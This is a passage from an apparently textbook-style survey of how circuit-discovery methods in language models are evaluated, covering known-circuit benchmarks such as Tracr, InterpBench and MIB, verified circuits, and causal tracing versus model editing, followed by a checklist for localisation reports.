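None of these tests can show whether a circuit is correct, because nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model. Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in the resulting model. They can then draw an ROC curve, as Conmy and colleagues did with published circuits, which plots the share of circuit edges found (the true-positive rate) against the share of other edges wrongly kept (the false-positive rate) over all thresholds.

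Even in a compiled network, which edges belong to the circuit can depend on how they are ablated. One Tracr model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token. Setting this edge to zero makes the program fail, which places the edge in the circuit, but inserting its value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt.

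Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits with the second kind of replacement but scored them against the first kind of key, so their methods appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the matching key, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly on both programs they tested. These results are weak evidence about how the methods perform on trained networks, because most weights in the tested networks are zero and the components hardly interact.

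Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks with known circuits. Geiger and colleagues had already turned their interchange interventions from a test into a training method. Gupta and colleagues made it stricter by adding the last of these steps:

1. They assign each step of a chosen program to a particular head or MLP.
2. During training, they swap a component's activation between two inputs, swap the same step in the program, and penalise the network if the results differ.
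3. They also swap activations in components without an assigned step, and penalise any change in the output.

Without the third step, the network solved the task but let unassigned components affect the answer, so it wasn't using only the intended circuit. The weights looked much like those of normally trained networks when the third step was included. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

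On 16 of the benchmark's networks, ACDC had a significantly larger area under the ROC curve than edge attribution patching (EAP), but was not significantly different from EAP-IG, the gradient-averaging variant. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones.

That inference is doubtful for gradient methods. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result, so EAP may do badly here for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. ACDC may also have an advantage, because its search uses the same kind of swap that training used to silence the other components. And each network performs only one small algorithm, so we can't assume these false-positive rates hold for a language model that does thousands of things.

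### Scores over many circuit sizes

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, to compare methods without committing to a threshold. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The benchmark then combines their faithfulness f into two scores, where k is the proportion of edges:

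CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f dk

CMD (circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − f| dk

A high CPR means the method finds components that help performance. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model, so scores above 100% count against the method. In the entry by Nikankin and colleagues, the baseline method had a CPR of 5.6 for IOI in Gemma-2, so its circuits averaged more than five times the full model's score. This result is useful for finding helpful edges, but the circuits don't describe the model faithfully.

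The table shows part of the CMD results. The second column gives the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) on one network with a known IOI circuit. The last column is the unweighted average of the published CMD scores over all 11 model-task combinations.

| Method | Known circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
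| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run on all |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run on all |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG (inputs) as the best method overall, but its lead in CMD is small, and three other methods did better on the known circuit. Exact patching did best on IOI in GPT-2 small but badly elsewhere. They point out that it measures each edge separately and that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. The shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation, because exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit, and noise from a small sample would not be expected to cause that.

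MIB also gives every percentage point of edges the same weight when it averages over sizes, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score, and circuits with less than 5% account for a twentieth. A method that recovered nothing until it had half of the edges, then improved linearly, would have a CMD of 0.75, the same as random scores on GPT-2 small. For a researcher who wants a short list, faithfulness at a few small sizes is more useful than either average.

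MIB also has the problem that Miller and colleagues identified. Its tests insert activations from a fixed corrupted prompt, and EAP did much better on IOI in GPT-2 small when it searched with those activations than when it used mean activations (0.03 versus 0.28, where lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search then resembles the test.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published in November 2025, the leaderboard remains open and participants made significant gains on the benchmark's other track, which covers locating particular concepts within activations. Progress on circuits looks slower. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores, changed only how they selected edges from them, and reduced the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Later entries may have changed the leaderboard rankings since these 2025 results.

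### Guarantees over a continuous range

A circuit can match the model with one set of replacement activations and fail with slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues rule this out by proof. For a reference input x, their patching guarantee is

|output of the circuit on x, with the rest set to α − output of the model on x| ≤ δ

for every α that the rest of the network could produce as its own input varies over a continuous range. Here δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. A neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, checks the whole range at once. A second guarantee keeps the replacement fixed and lets x vary instead.

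They tested this on small image networks. To build each circuit, they started with the whole network and removed a component whenever the circuit stayed within the tolerance without it. In the ordinary versions, they checked the tolerance with zeros or average activations, while in the certified version, the verifier had to confirm it for the whole range.

| Images | Components in the network | Components in the certified circuit | Circuits found with zeros that meet the guarantee | Circuits found with averages that meet it | Seconds per certified circuit |
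|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 65.6 | 46% | 33% | 5,409 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 34.3 | 38% | 41% | 2,907 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 58% | 56% | 715 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.4 | 57% | 63% | 176 |

More than half of the ordinary circuits for photographs and traffic signs could therefore fail within the range, as could roughly 40% of those for digits and runways, even though they had about as many components as the certified ones. But the certified circuit for CIFAR-10 keeps 91% of the filters, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens. Each guarantee also covers only about three reference images, and it limits how far the outputs can differ without establishing what any component does. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The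 largest network here has 72 components, and each of its circuits took an hour and a half.

### Use outside the original test

A localisation is more convincing if it predicts something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases. It did so in only 0.4% of cases when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added length wasn't the cause. This result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but not the exact list of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

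A more ambitious use of causal tracing is to choose which weights to edit to change a fact the model recalls. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit, as we would expect it to if it showed where the model recalls the fact.

One possible explanation is that the localisation was wrong. There is independent reason to suspect this, because the peak that causal tracing finds in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL nearly disappears when researchers replace the subject instead of adding noise.

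On the other reading, editing is a different problem from tracing. Tracing shows which states carry the information the model uses for its present answer, whereas an edit has to make the model produce a new one. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in an early layer can write the new answer into the stream for later layers to use, even if the old answer came from somewhere else. The best layer to edit could then differ from the layer that stores the fact, even if the localisation is perfect.

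The second reading is enough to explain the mismatch, so the mismatch alone is no reason to reject a localisation. But both readings may be partly right, and to test the first, a researcher would have to check the same layers with other prompts and other kinds of corruption.

The finding does undermine the argument that a successful edit shows the localisation was correct, which Hase and colleagues note many studies use to validate their results. A successful edit at the chosen site doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the site is necessary, or that another site wouldn't work better. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) directly examines this argument. In repair experiments in 2026, Labiosa and colleagues also found that the layers their diagnostics flagged could be the worst places to intervene. A study that relies on editing should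 therefore make the same edit, with the same effort, at sites the localisation did not select.

### What a localisation report should contain

A reader can judge an identified set if the report includes:

- the exact claim, meaning the behaviour, the range of prompts and the role of each component;
- the signed effects of all components, not only those above the threshold, with the selection rule and the number of prompts;
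- how the set changes with the threshold and with new prompts;
- faithfulness on prompts that the search did not use, with the formula, the replacement activations, the order of averaging and the spread across prompts;
- the result of removing the set, and of removing the same groups from both the set and the full model;
- the effect of removing members of the set singly and in groups;
- a comparison with random sets of equal size that also connect the input to the output;
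- any type of component that the search left out or the tests left intact, such as the MLPs in the IOI study.
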